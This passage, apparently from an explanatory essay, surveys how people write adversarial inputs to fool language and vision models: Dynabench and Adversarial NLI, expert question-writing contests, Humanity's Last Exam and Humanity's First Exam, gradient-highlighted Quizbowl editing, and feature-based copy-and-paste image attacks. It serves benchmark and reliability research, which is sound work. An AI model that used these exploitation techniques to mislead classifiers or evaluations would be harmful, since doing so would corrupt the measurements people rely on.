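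Dynabench began with four tasks. Adversarial NLI and *Beat the AI* supplied the first rounds for inference and question answering, and new projects covered sentiment and hate speech. The fourth inference round used two models with different designs, which partly addressed the weakness of the RoBERTa-only group. Writers were also asked to explain separately why their label was right and why the model might get it wrong. For hate speech, the organisers hired and trained analysts instead of using crowdworkers. For about half of their entries in the later rounds, the analysts also wrote a version with minimal changes that reversed the correct label.

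Kiela and colleagues reported verified error rates between 33% and 44% on the four tasks and concluded that language processing was "far from solved". The 33.2% rate for inference is hard to reconcile with the 9.5% that Nie and colleagues reported across their three rounds. The fourth round added only about a thousand items to some 169,000, too few to raise the combined rate that much, so the 33.2% may cover only the newest data.

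The launch announcement said that the process "cannot saturate", since a new round can always begin with better models. This works only if people can still find failures, and Kiela and colleagues were already less confident that crowdworkers could. Verified error rates were below one in ten, and they predicted that expert linguists would become essential.

Kiela and colleagues also answered several objections to the approach. One was that people trying to fool a model write unnatural text. The group acknowledged this risk and recommended mixing adversarial data with ordinary data. Earlier results from Bartolo and colleagues supported that recommendation. RoBERTa's F1 on SQuAD was 83 after training on 10,000 SQuAD questions but 72 after training on 10,000 questions written to fool RoBERTa. Adding the adversarial questions to the full SQuAD training set did not hurt performance on SQuAD.

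Another worry was that writers would target the latest model's weaknesses while new models might again fail on inputs from earlier rounds. Kiela and colleagues proposed testing each new model on every earlier round. They had no full answer to the objection that inputs chosen to fool today's models may not suit future ones. Their best suggestion was to target a varied group of good models and assume that future models would have similar difficulties.

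Dynabench worked most easily for tasks with a fixed set of labels or an answer that could be highlighted in a passage. For models that generate free text, Kiela and colleagues suggested converting the task to multiple choice or letting the human writer judge whether the model's output was good enough.

They agreed that the method was expensive. Writing and checking an item for Adversarial NLI cost about $1.00, against $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI. They argued that the extra money could be well spent if adversarial datasets stayed useful for longer.

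### Questions about images

In a 2021 project by Sheng and colleagues, also run on Dynabench, writers asked a model questions about photographs. People scored 91% on the resulting test questions, while the best model that the writers had not targeted scored 33.5%. Most models given the image did about as well as a text-only model or a baseline that always gave the most common answer to each type of question, both of which scored 27%.

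The target model scored 10% rather than zero, probably because the usual scoring method compares a model's answer with ten people's answers and gives partial credit for matching a few of them. When all ten people agreed, the model scored about 0.1%. A retrained copy scored 27%, so the writers had again exploited some weaknesses specific to one trained copy. But the retrained copy did no better than unrelated models, which suggests that most failures were widely shared.

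Much of the difficulty came from counting and from reading text in the picture. Questions answered with a number made up 42% of the test set, compared with 12% of the ordinary dataset, and yes/no questions fell from 38% to 18%. The highest-scoring model was smaller than many of the others but had a component for reading text.

Sheng and colleagues compared their verified fooling rate of 37.7% with the 9.5% for Adversarial NLI and concluded that models were much easier to fool about images. That may be true, but part of the difference comes from the rules. Sheng's writers could ask anything about a photograph, whereas the Adversarial NLI writers had to produce a statement with an assigned label.

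### Expert writers at the 2022 shared task

A 2022 contest on Dynabench, held by the First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection (DADC), was a small test of the prediction about expert linguists. Each team submitted 100 questions about short passages, aiming to fool a leading question answering model. The team with the highest verified error rate won.

*longhorns at DADC 2022* (Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) describes how the first-placed team worked. The team came from linguistics and computing departments at the University of Texas at Austin. They listed linguistic features and kinds of reasoning that they expected to be difficult, then tested them on the model. The model did better than they had expected, so they also asked it questions that had no answer, to see how it chose its answers. The model confidently named the Texas colonist Stephen Austin when it was given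 a passage about him and asked who won a Golden Globe. When the question was gibberish, it picked words from the passage that were near words that also appeared in the question. The team inferred that the model relied on two shortcuts: choosing something of the right type, such as a person for a "who" question, and choosing something near matching words.

The team then wrote questions where these shortcuts led to a wrong answer. One passage described wide belts of dust around stars, with radii over 50 AU (one AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), and narrow belts of 20 to 30 AU with "relatively sharp boundaries". The team asked how to classify a belt of 80 to 90 AU with relatively sharp boundaries. The model answered "narrow", apparently because the question repeated the passage's phrase about boundaries.

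In another passage, the Grand Ole Opry, a country music show, moved to the Hillsboro Theatre in October 1934 and to the Dixie Tabernacle on June 13, 1936. Asked which venue hosted the show on June 13, 1935, the model wrongly chose the Dixie Tabernacle. The team also used questions whose meaning changes at the last word, and pronouns that refer to something several clauses away.

The model got 62% of the team's official questions wrong, though the organisers had not yet validated the result when Kovatchev and colleagues reported it. Validation matters because at least one of the published examples looks doubtful. It asks which nine composers Aaron Copland was excited to be close to in Paris, and the team's answer includes all nine. The passage says he was excited to be close to six of them, then adds that three others "also impressed him". The model named only the first three, so its answer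 was incomplete whether the correct list has six names or nine.

Kovatchev and colleagues found that the model handled most question types well, even when experts wrote the questions. Only a few strategies fooled it more than half the time.

A team of three with postgraduate training in linguistics and language processing fooled the same model with 45 of 100 questions, before verification. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) say that ten more should have counted but that the word-overlap measure marked the model's answers as correct. In one case, the question was what a producer had been working on, and the correct answer was a sequel to *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy*. The model gave the title of the original film, which shared enough words with the correct answer to pass.

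Romero Diaz and colleagues exploited the model's tendency to give short answers. For example, they asked for the "full location" of a television plot, and the model answered "South Pacific Ocean" when they wanted "a mysterious island somewhere in the South Pacific Ocean". Such an error has little to do with reasoning, and the team thought many of their successful questions were unnatural.

The two teams disagreed about working in groups. Kovatchev and colleagues had the impression that larger groups wrote better questions. Romero Diaz and colleagues measured the time per success, which was about 26 minutes for one person working alone, 46 minutes of combined time for pairs, and 74 for groups of three. Pairs did succeed on a slightly larger share of their questions, but these numbers are small, with only five successes for the groups of three. Even 26 minutes is long compared with *Beat the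 AI*, where crowdworkers had spent 11 or 12 minutes on a session of up to five successful questions against BERT or RoBERTa.

### Adversarial NLI and Dynabench since then

Adversarial NLI remains harder for current models than many datasets of its age, though they have made large gains on it. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight language models in November 2026. Averaged over the three rounds, Grok 4.7 scored 77.9% on a sample of the items, Qwen3.8-27B scored 75.2% and GPT-4o scored 71.4%. The RoBERTa model that Nie and colleagues had trained on the dataset scored 56.1%. All the language models except Grok answered without reasoning first, and the study did not include the strongest models of 2026, which might score higher.

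Those scores may not have much room to rise, since individual checkers matched the writer's label only about 85% of the time when Nie and colleagues collected the data. The gains don't seem to come from memorising the items, at least where this can be checked. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched public training data closely related to that of two of their models and found many of the Wikipedia passages but only 1–4% of the longer hypotheses.

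Models with narrow training still fail on the old adversarial inputs. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) describes a small model that represents sentences as graphs of simple claims. After training on SNLI, it scored about 90% on that dataset but between 28.5% and 33% on the three adversarial rounds, which is no better than guessing.

Dynabench grew quickly at first. In *Dynatask* (2022), Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues report that the platform had hosted 24 tasks and 38 rounds of data collection, in which 5,595 crowdworkers had produced 559,229 examples. Adding a task had once taken months of programming, but a new system reduced the work to writing a short configuration file. The platform was also being used for more than data collection, and one machine translation contest used it only to evaluate and rank models.

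The platform then passed from Facebook to MLCommons, an organisation known for its benchmarks of machine learning hardware. MLCommons set up a working group to develop the platform so that it could test datasets and training methods as well as models. Kiela and colleagues' original code repository now directs visitors to MLCommons. It is unclear whether anyone still uses the site to write adversarial inputs.

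## Hard exams and easy questions for current language models

Current language models can answer many of the questions that fooled the target models on Dynabench. So people looking for failures now tend to write either questions at the edge of expert knowledge, which test how much a model can do at its best, or questions that almost anyone could answer, which test whether people can rely on it. Both approaches usually involve black-box probing, since companies rarely let outsiders examine the internals of their leading models.

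### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known collection of expert questions is Humanity's Last Exam, which the research non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in early 2025. It has 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another is which syllables in a Hebrew verse from the Psalms end in a consonant, according to recent research on medieval pronunciation.

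*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes how questions were chosen. Each question needed one short, checkable answer that a web search would not find. The organisers also tested each question on several *frontier models*, the most capable ones at the time, and rejected it if the models answered correctly. Models can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question, so those questions passed this test if the models did worse on average than random guessing.

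People made more than 70,000 attempts and produced about 13,000 questions that stumped the models. Reviewers with graduate degrees then gave each question one to three reviews, suggesting improvements. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that 6,000 candidates remained after this first round. In a second round, organisers and expert reviewers approved the best. The organisers kept some approved questions private to check whether a model did suspiciously well on the public ones.

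The $500,000 prize fund paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, which probably mattered more to many academics than the money.

GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 8.0%, even though the exam accepted only questions that models had failed. The organisers attributed the nonzero scores to randomness, since a model that misses a question once may get it right on another try. The models failed each accepted question on one occasion, but they may still be able to solve it.

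### Errors in the answer key

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using one of its agents and independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

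The review process partly explains this. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

Ríos also blames the rule that models had to fail each question, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions and 50 of them have wrong answer keys. A model that knows the subject will fail nearly all of those 50, because it gives the true answer. If it also fails 15% of the 950 sound questions, about 142 of those are accepted. Questions with wrong keys were 5% of the submissions but are about 26% of the accepted questions. Any test that admits only questions that models fail will collect mistakes this way, so it needs more careful checking than an ordinary test.

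The organisers disputed the size of the problem. In their own check of a health-related subset, experts disagreed with 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, which is closer to FutureHouse's method. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its audit.

Even the lower figure affects how to interpret a high score. A model that always gave the true answer would lose marks wherever the answer key was wrong, so a model could score close to 100% only by repeating the key's mistakes.

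### Later scores and the mathematicians' meeting

The exam's organisers wrote in 2025 that models might plausibly pass 50% by the end of that year. GPT-5, released that summer, scored 25.3%. By 12 February 2026 the top score was still only 48.4%, from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. The article puts human experts at around 90% in their own fields. Much stronger models have appeared since February, and the exam has lost some of its standing. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, now lists the full exam among its "legacy evaluations" and uses a version called HLE-Diamond in its main index, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

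In May 2025 about thirty mathematicians met in Berkeley, California, to write FrontierMath benchmark problems that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve. Each success earned $7,500, and over a weekend they wrote ten such problems. One participant, the number theorist Ken Ono, posed a problem he thought suitable for a doctoral student. He said the model looked up the relevant literature, tried a simpler version and then solved the original, all in about ten minutes.

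AI systems have since gone well beyond problems set for students. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions two examples from 2026. One is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Levent Alpöge reported the other, a formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for computer-checkable mathematics.

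Expert questions are becoming harder to write, and more prize money can't fully solve the problem. A mathematician who wants to stump a leading model may need a problem that other mathematicians can't solve either, which leaves no gold answer to score the model against. It also becomes harder to find people who can judge whether the question was fair.

### Short questions that spread online

Easy questions avoid this problem because anyone can check the answers. When a model that can do advanced mathematics gets an easy question wrong, people share the question on social media.

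Once a failure becomes famous, models tend to get that question right but still fail on close variants. Leading models eventually counted the r's in "strawberry" correctly, for example, but still miscounted when the word was misspelled with an extra r. Success on the famous version is therefore weak evidence of the underlying skill, because developers may have trained the model on it, or the model may have seen the answer in the many articles about the failure.

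Another question spread widely in early 2026: if someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is a short distance away, should they walk or drive? Several models recommended walking, but the right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The question requires no specialist knowledge, and the model doesn't have to count letters or interpret an image, so tokenization and poor image recognition can't explain the mistake.

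The question is imperfect because it never states that the car is at home, and a reader in a hurry might treat it as a question about short journeys. If models stopped failing once a writer fixed the question by adding where the car is, the original would look more like a test of whether they notice an unstated condition than of whether they can reason from it.

### What the written reasoning gives the writer

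A model's written reasoning can suggest which repair to try. If the reasoning on the car wash question compares time, fuel and the benefits of exercise but never mentions where the car is, this suggests the model treated the question as a choice between two ways for a person to travel. If the reasoning mentions that the car must be at the car wash and still ends with advice to walk, something probably went wrong later. The two failures call for different follow-up questions, but both produce the answer "walk", so the answer alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

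A model's reasoning is also useful to question writers when its answer is right. The rules for Humanity's Last Exam encouraged writers to change a question, for example by adding answer choices, if a model had reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning. Otherwise, a lucky guess would have led the writer to drop a question that the model couldn't really solve.

The writer still has to test each suspicion by changing the question and running it again. A writer who reads long explanations may also write questions that target only the steps that look odd, and miss the model's actual weakness because it leaves no trace in the text.

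On Humanity's Last Exam, several models' accuracy rose with the length of their output up to about 16,000 tokens and fell beyond that. The organisers concluded that a larger reasoning budget is not always better. An equally plausible explanation is that models write the most when a question is hard for them, so a very long answer could be a sign of difficulty.

A model's stated confidence has been much less helpful. The exam's organisers asked models to give a percentage confidence with each answer and compared this with how often the answers were right. The typical gap was more than 70 percentage points for most models and 50 for GPT-5, so a writer who looked for low confidence would have missed most of the failures.

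### Humanity's First Exam

On 24 November 2026 Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark meant to measure how reliably models answer questions that most people find simple. Kelly and colleagues began with widely shared posts on X and Reddit that showed newly released models making elementary mistakes. The posts fell into five areas: logic, visual perception, arithmetic and counting, following constraints, and questions with a false premise.

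The team expanded these into a pilot set of 500 prompts, with further examples from public lists of failures and from elementary reasoning tests. Many prompts needed several skills at once, which made it hard to tell what had caused an error. The team therefore labelled the skills in each prompt and grouped similar ones into 23 narrower abilities, such as object counting and colour identification.

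They then wrote new questions, called *seeds*, which had not appeared online. A seed had to meet three requirements:

- It tests a single ability.
- At least one of five models gets it wrong at least once in four runs. Google and Anthropic had each made two of the five, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-5.5.
- It is simple to explain, people can solve it with common sense or by looking, and a failure seems absurd for a model that is otherwise so capable.

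The last requirement, which the team called "virality criteria", is unusual for a test. It keeps out obscure trick questions, but it also favours embarrassing failures over harmful ones.

The second requirement is much weaker than the filter for Humanity's Last Exam. Five models each attempt a question four times, and the question meets the requirement if any of the 20 attempts is wrong. A question that every model answered correctly 95% of the time would still have a 64% chance of meeting it. This suits a test of reliability, since it allows questions that models usually get right. But because every question must have caused at least one error, the exam can't be used to measure how often models fail on easy questions in general.

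The process produced 321 seeds. The final benchmark has 544 prompts covering 20 of the abilities, grouped into 136 *families* of one seed and three variations. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that the variations change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. A model that has only learned the answer to one version should therefore fail on the others.

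One public prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The answer is green, yellow, white, blue and blue.

Google DeepMind has published only 112 of the prompts and keeps the other 432 private so that developers can't train on them. It is also looking for new prompts through a public contest, which runs until 15 December and offers $50,000 worth of merchandise to people who submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

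### Right once and right every time

Two measures describe how a model does over repeated attempts. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k are correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, and pass^k is the probability that all k are correct. The two are equal for a single attempt, and the difference between them grows with more attempts. A model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time has a pass@4 of 99.99% and a pass^4 of 66%.

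Researchers usually estimate these chances from a fixed number of runs. If a model answers a prompt six times and gets five right, there are 15 ways to choose four of the answers, and five of them leave out the wrong one. The estimated pass^4 is therefore 5/15, or 33%, although the model was right 83% of the time. Its pass@4 is 100%, since any four answers include at least three correct ones.

Humanity's First Exam extends both measures to families of four prompts. According to Faisal, Google DeepMind ran each prompt six times, without web search or code, and *family pass^4* requires four correct answers to each prompt in the family, 16 in all. If a model always gets three of the prompts right and gets the fourth right 90% of the time, its average score on single attempts is 97.5%, but its family pass^4 is 0.9^4, or about 66%. If it always fails the fourth prompt, its average is 75% and its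 family pass^4 is zero.

*Family pass@4* is the lenient counterpart. Faisal describes it as solving a family at least once, which could mean solving each of the four prompts at least once or getting any answer in the family right. The second would be far easier.

### How the models did

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of single attempts correctly and reached 100% on family pass@4, but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came fifth with 80.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. Rojas (2026) points out in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the results depend on how much computation each model may use per answer, so a change in settings could alter the ranking.

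Those family scores are higher than they would be if errors fell at random. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single attempts right. If it had been equally likely to get any prompt wrong, the chance of 16 correct answers in a row would have been 0.978^16, or about 70%. The actual figure was 92.4%, so its errors must have been concentrated in a few families. By a rough estimate, it got about 30% of answers wrong in those families and almost none wrong in the others.

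When deciding what to use a model for, people can work around a weakness that affects only certain tasks, if someone has identified those tasks. A small risk spread over every task would be hard to avoid.

Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, although only 58% of the prompts included an image. Misjudging a position, direction or path made up 31% of the wrong answers, and miscounting objects 23%.

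People did less well than the benchmark's name suggests. A seed was included in the final set only if at least three of four raters answered it correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The top models scored 96–98%, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the models also answered the variations. Some of the raters' errors were probably lapses of attention that they would have corrected on a second look. But the benchmark's implied standard is a person who gets all 16 answers right, and a single-attempt score doesn't measure how often people do that.

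### Missing ability or unreliable ability

A model that fails an easy question may lack the ability the question tests, or it may have the ability but not apply it every time. In the second case, asking several times and taking the most common answer can give a more dependable result, but this doesn't help when the model is usually wrong.

The perfect scores on family pass@4 suggest that the models fail because they are unreliable. Each of the top five models could produce correct answers in every family and, if the measure is read strictly, solved every prompt at least once. The concentration of errors also fits this explanation, since a model that gets seven answers in ten right on its worst families can evidently do the task some of the time.

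However, a model can sometimes give the right answer without being able to do the task. Many of the prompts ask for a small number. A model that couldn't count the steaming mugs and guessed among four plausible numbers would have a 68% chance of being right at least once in four attempts, and a 99% chance in 16. Guessing is less likely to explain a correct answer about the neon sign, which requires five colours in the right order.

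A model might also have a cruder version of the ability, such as estimating the number of objects instead of counting them. A person who glances at a bowl of apples and says "about nine" will often be exactly right, but less often as the number of apples grows. That person is estimating every time, even when the answer is right. If a model also estimates, its answers will vary from run to run and look like unreliable counting, although it never counted.

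A language model can solve hard problems and still fail easy ones. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. The model solved 99.9% of randomly scrambled puzzles that it had not seen in training. But when Bhatia gave it a puzzle one move from being finished, it made a few wrong moves and then an illegal one. It failed in the same way on a puzzle that was already solved.

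The model gave its first mistakes a probability of more than 97%, so asking again would not have helped. It had learned from random puzzles, and only about one random puzzle in three million is within 20 moves of the solution. Its ability to solve the puzzle had looked general, but it covered only the kind of position that appeared in the training data.

Large commercial models have seen far more varied data, so the experiment shows only that such a gap is possible. It does explain why a model's success on much harder tasks is weak evidence that it can do an easy one. The car wash question may be another example. Ordinary text presumably contains plenty of advice about walking short distances but very little about whether to take a car to a car wash, because nobody needs to ask.

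In Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues found that reasoning for longer before answering helped models much more with text and symbols than with images. Extra reasoning lets a model check its work, which should help if it has the necessary ability but applies it unreliably. It can't do much for a model that has misread the image. Unreliability therefore better explains many of the text failures, while many of the visual failures probably reflect an ability that is missing or too crude for the task.

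The writer of a question can partly work out why a model fails it by running the question many times, then doing the same with variations. If the model nearly always fails one version but never fails very similar ones, the cause is probably the wording or some detail of the picture. Occasional errors across all the versions suggest that the model has the ability but applies it unreliably, while consistent failure across all of them suggests that it lacks the ability.

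## Writing with a view of the model's internals

A writer who sees only a model's answers has to guess why one wording fools it and another doesn't. Wallace and colleagues tried to reduce this guesswork by highlighting the words that most influenced the model's answer. Their writers came from Quizbowl, an academic quiz competition for schools and universities. A Quizbowl question is a paragraph of clues to a single answer, ordered from obscure to easy. Players can "buzz" (interrupt) as soon as they know the answer, so those who know more can answer sooner.

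Quizbowl writers know how to make a question hard but fair for people. However, many clues that are hard for people are easy for machines. Few players remember every aria in an opera, but a simple program can identify *Madama Butterfly* from the words "Un Bel Di". The word "martensite" appears only in questions whose answer is steel, so a program can answer them with one rule.

The study had two target models. One was a *retrieval system*, which uses a search engine to find stored text that matches the words of the question. The other was a recurrent neural network, which reads the words in order and chooses an answer from a fixed list. In the first round everyone wrote against the retrieval system, and in the second they wrote against one or the other.

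### How the highlighting works

For the neural network, the highlighting showed the gradient version of the word-importance score. To derive it, imagine multiplying the word's embedding vᵢ by a number t, which falls from 1 (the word unchanged) to 0 (an embedding of all zeros). By the chain rule, the slope of the answer's probability f at t = 1 is

df/dt = ∂f/∂vᵢ · vᵢ,

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If f changed along a straight line, lowering t from 1 to 0 would reduce f by exactly this amount, which is the word's score.

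For example, suppose the embedding is (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.1, −0.05). The score is 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25, so removing the word would lower the probability by an estimated 25 percentage points.

The estimate can be far off when the model is nearly certain, because probabilities flatten out as they approach 100%. Suppose f = σ(z), with the same σ as in item response theory, and one clue contributes 6 to z while everything else contributes nothing. Removing the clue would lower the probability from σ(6), or 99.8%, to σ(0), or 50%, but the gradient score predicts a fall of only 1.5 points. In this simple case the flattening shrinks every word's score by the same factor, so the highlighting could still rank the words correctly.

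Redundant clues are a bigger problem for a writer. If two clues each give away the answer, removing only one changes little, so both may get low scores. Even exact scores would have this problem, because each score measures the effect of removing a single word.

The retrieval system had no gradients to compute. Instead, its search engine highlighted the words that matched its stored text. The study's best-known results come from questions written against this system, so they show what writers can do with highlighted words but aren't evidence about gradients.

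### Editing the Brahms question

The author typed a question on one side of the screen, and the model's top five answers appeared on the other. If the top answer was correct, the interface marked the point in the question where the model first got it right. Another panel showed the highlighted words, and everything updated as the author typed. Authors had no time limit and could submit a question even if it didn't fool the model. The aim was to make the model answer wrongly or, failing that, to delay its correct answer as long as possible.

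Wallace and colleagues illustrate the process with a question about Johannes Brahms:

1. The first draft says that Karl Ferdinand Pohl showed this composer some pieces, on which the composer based his *Variations on a Theme by Haydn*. The system buzzes with the right answer after the word "composer".
2. The author sees that Pohl's name appears in the Wikipedia article on Brahms. The new version replaces it with a description of his job, archivist of the Vienna Musikverein. It also names the theme, "Chorale St. Antoni", and adds that Ignaz Pleyel may have written it. The system now answers Frédéric Chopin.
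3. The author adds a sentence saying that the composer turned the theme into *Variations on a Theme by Haydn* while spending the summer in Tutzing. The system recognises the title and answers Brahms again.
4. The author gives the title in German, *Variationen über ein Thema von Haydn*, and the system fails.

These edits test different things. Replacing Pohl's name with his job adds a step, since the solver may have to work out who the archivist was. Translating the title only stops the system from matching a string of English words. This works well against a search engine, but a failure is very weak evidence about the system's reasoning.

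### How people and machines did on the questions

The project produced 1,213 questions by 115 authors, 807 written against the retrieval system and 406 against the neural network. To check that the questions were fair, Wallace and colleagues mixed 60 of them with 60 regular questions from a national high school championship and read them to intermediate and expert players. The players evidently didn't find the adversarial questions harder. They answered 89.7% of them correctly and 84.2% of the regular ones, a difference that isn't statistically significant (p = 0.16). They also buzzed earlier on the adversarial questions, with 41.6% of the text still unread, compared with 28.3% for the regular ones.

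The adversarial questions were harder for models, including a deep averaging network that was never a target. This network averages the embeddings of all the words and so ignores their order. Its accuracy was 32.4% on complete questions from the first round, compared with 54.1% on regular questions. Early clues were difficult in both sets, with accuracy of about 10% over the first quarter of a question. The gap opened mainly in the middle third, which is also where players buzz most often.

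Wallace and colleagues then held a live match of forty questions written against the retrieval system. The computer player was Studio Ousia's system, then the strongest at Quizbowl. It had beaten a team of experts 475–200 on regular questions in 2017, but it lost this match 300–30 to a human team of similar strength.

The two matches had different human players as well as different questions, but the change of players is unlikely to explain a swing this large. It's less clear that the system the questions fooled was unrelated to the one the writers had used. Studio Ousia's system combined a neural classifier with its own retrieval system, so the writers had been practising against something similar to one of its parts. At a second, larger event, seven human teams played several models on more than 400 questions written against the neural network. The human teams won every match, though a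 few were close.

### Why the questions transferred in only one direction

Questions written against the retrieval system also caused errors in both neural models. But questions written against the recurrent network lowered the neural models' scores and had little effect on the retrieval system.

Wallace and colleagues suggest that names explain the difference. They measured how many of the named people, places and works in each question also appeared in training questions with the same answer. The average overlap was 0.46 for regular questions, 0.44 for those written against the recurrent network and 0.35 for those written against the retrieval system.

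A search engine usually finds the right text if the question contains a distinctive name, so a writer has to remove or disguise the names to fool it. The neural models relied on those names too, but a writer can often fool the recurrent network by changing the phrasing and leaving the names in. The search engine still finds the right text after that kind of change.

For example, in a question about Tiananmen Square, the recurrent network recognised a clue that mentioned the newspaper *World Economic Herald*, but stopped recognising it when the author added an unfamiliar clue about "the history of shaving". That phrase is a joking name for a poster of Communist leaders, from the bearded Marx to the clean-shaven Mao. The retrieval system mostly ignored clues it couldn't match, so the addition didn't disrupt it.

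An attack that removes a shortcut many models use may therefore transfer better than one that adds something that confuses a single model. The evidence covers only three models, all primitive by today's standards, but the reasoning doesn't depend on their size.

### When the highlighting helped and when it didn't

In one question about conic sections, the interface highlighted "ellipse" and "parabola". The question's writer replaced the phrase containing them with a clue about a solid "whose area is given by one-third Pi r squared times height", and the retrieval system switched from the correct answer to "sphere". Wallace and colleagues present this as a success for the highlighting, but the edit also introduced a mistake, because the formula gives the volume of a cone, not its area. A checker who knew the formula should have sent the question back.

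Another author first deleted the opening sentence of a question, which made the question easier for the model. The author then replaced a highlighted word, "molecules", with "species", and the model failed.

The highlighting didn't help an author who was writing a question about Huey Long, the Louisiana politician. One clue was that Long, as a senator, supported Paraguay in the Chaco War because he thought Standard Oil was backing Bolivia. The author replaced this with a clue about two men who had endorsed Long's campaign, Milo Reno and Charles Coughlin. The recurrent network still answered correctly. The author then changed Coughlin's name to "a Catholic priest and radio show host", with the same result, and eventually gave up. The question probably had several clues that were each sufficient, so the model could still answer each time the author removed the most important one.

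Several authors who came to the live events said the interface was most useful for spotting "stock" clues, which question writers often reuse. One author had mentioned in a question about the Congress of Vienna that Kraków became a free city, and realised how common the clue was only when the model answered immediately. Jordan Brownstein, a national champion, thought machines were better at questions that referred directly to battles or poetry. He also said that the variety of the authors' writing styles made questions harder for machines.

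Authors could have learned some of this without the highlighting. If a model buzzes as soon as it reads the words "free city", an author can guess from the answer alone that the phrase is a stock clue. The highlighting is more useful when the model answers at the end of a long sentence and the author doesn't know which words prompted the answer. The project's website, QANTA's *Adversarial Writing of Quiz Bowl Questions*, offers the full edit histories along with the questions, so anyone can study how authors reacted.

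### From words to features

A word-importance score tells a writer which word to change but not what to change it to. Researchers who want more detail look at *neurons*, the individual units whose activations make up a network's internal state, or at *features*, patterns of activation that correspond to something recognisable, such as noodles or the state of Texas. A person can turn a feature into an adversarial input in four steps:

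1. Find a feature that makes a particular wrong answer more likely.
2. Describe the feature in ordinary words.
3. Add something to the input that fits the description but leaves the correct answer unchanged.
4. Run the model, and have other people confirm the correct answer.

Researchers first did this with images. In *Activation Atlas* (2019), Shan Carter and colleagues made a map of what an image classifier had learned. They ran a million photographs through the network, recorded activations and arranged them so that similar ones were close together. They then averaged the activations in each small area of the map and generated a picture to represent each average. The result looks like a sheet of thumbnails that a person can scan.

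Carter and colleagues compared the parts of the map that mattered for similar classes. Pictures resembling noodles appeared for "wok" but not for "frying pan", so they pasted noodles onto a photograph of a frying pan, and the classifier labelled it a wok. For "great white shark" they noticed something that looked like a baseball, perhaps because red stitching resembles a shark's open mouth. When they pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the classifier labelled it a great white shark.

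Researchers call these *copy-and-paste attacks*. The noodle example is more relevant to everyday use than the baseball example, because people cook noodles in frying pans, while baseballs rarely appear in photographs of whales. A classifier that identifies a pan by its contents will make the same mistake in ordinary kitchens.

Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas made the second step more exact in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020). They described each neuron with a logical formula, such as "water and not blue", instead of a single word. To choose the formula, they compared the set N of places where the neuron was strongly active with the set C of places where the formula was true, and calculated

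IoU = |N ∩ C| / |N ∪ C|,

the size of the overlap divided by the size of the two sets combined. A score of 1 means a perfect match. A program built longer formulas out of shorter ones with "and", "or" and "not", keeping those that scored best.

They also applied the method to language. In a network for natural language inference, some neurons responded to the word "nobody" in the second statement and pushed the prediction towards contradiction. One text said that three women were preparing a meal in a kitchen, and the network correctly predicted that it entailed "The ladies are cooking." When Mu and Andreas changed this statement to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the network predicted that the text contradicted it. The text clearly doesn't contradict the new statement, though people might disagree about whether it entails it or leaves it open, since someone else could be cooking too.

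Carter's method depends on a person noticing something odd on a map. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2022), Stephen Casper and colleagues instead chose a wrong class and used an image generator and the classifier's gradients to create a patch that pushed the classifier towards it. Many of the patches looked like recognisable objects, so a person could name the object and paste in a real photograph of it. A later method by Casper's group automated that step too, and found hundreds of attacks without human help by searching for natural images whose activations resembled those of the synthetic patches.

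### Monitor and the number 9.11

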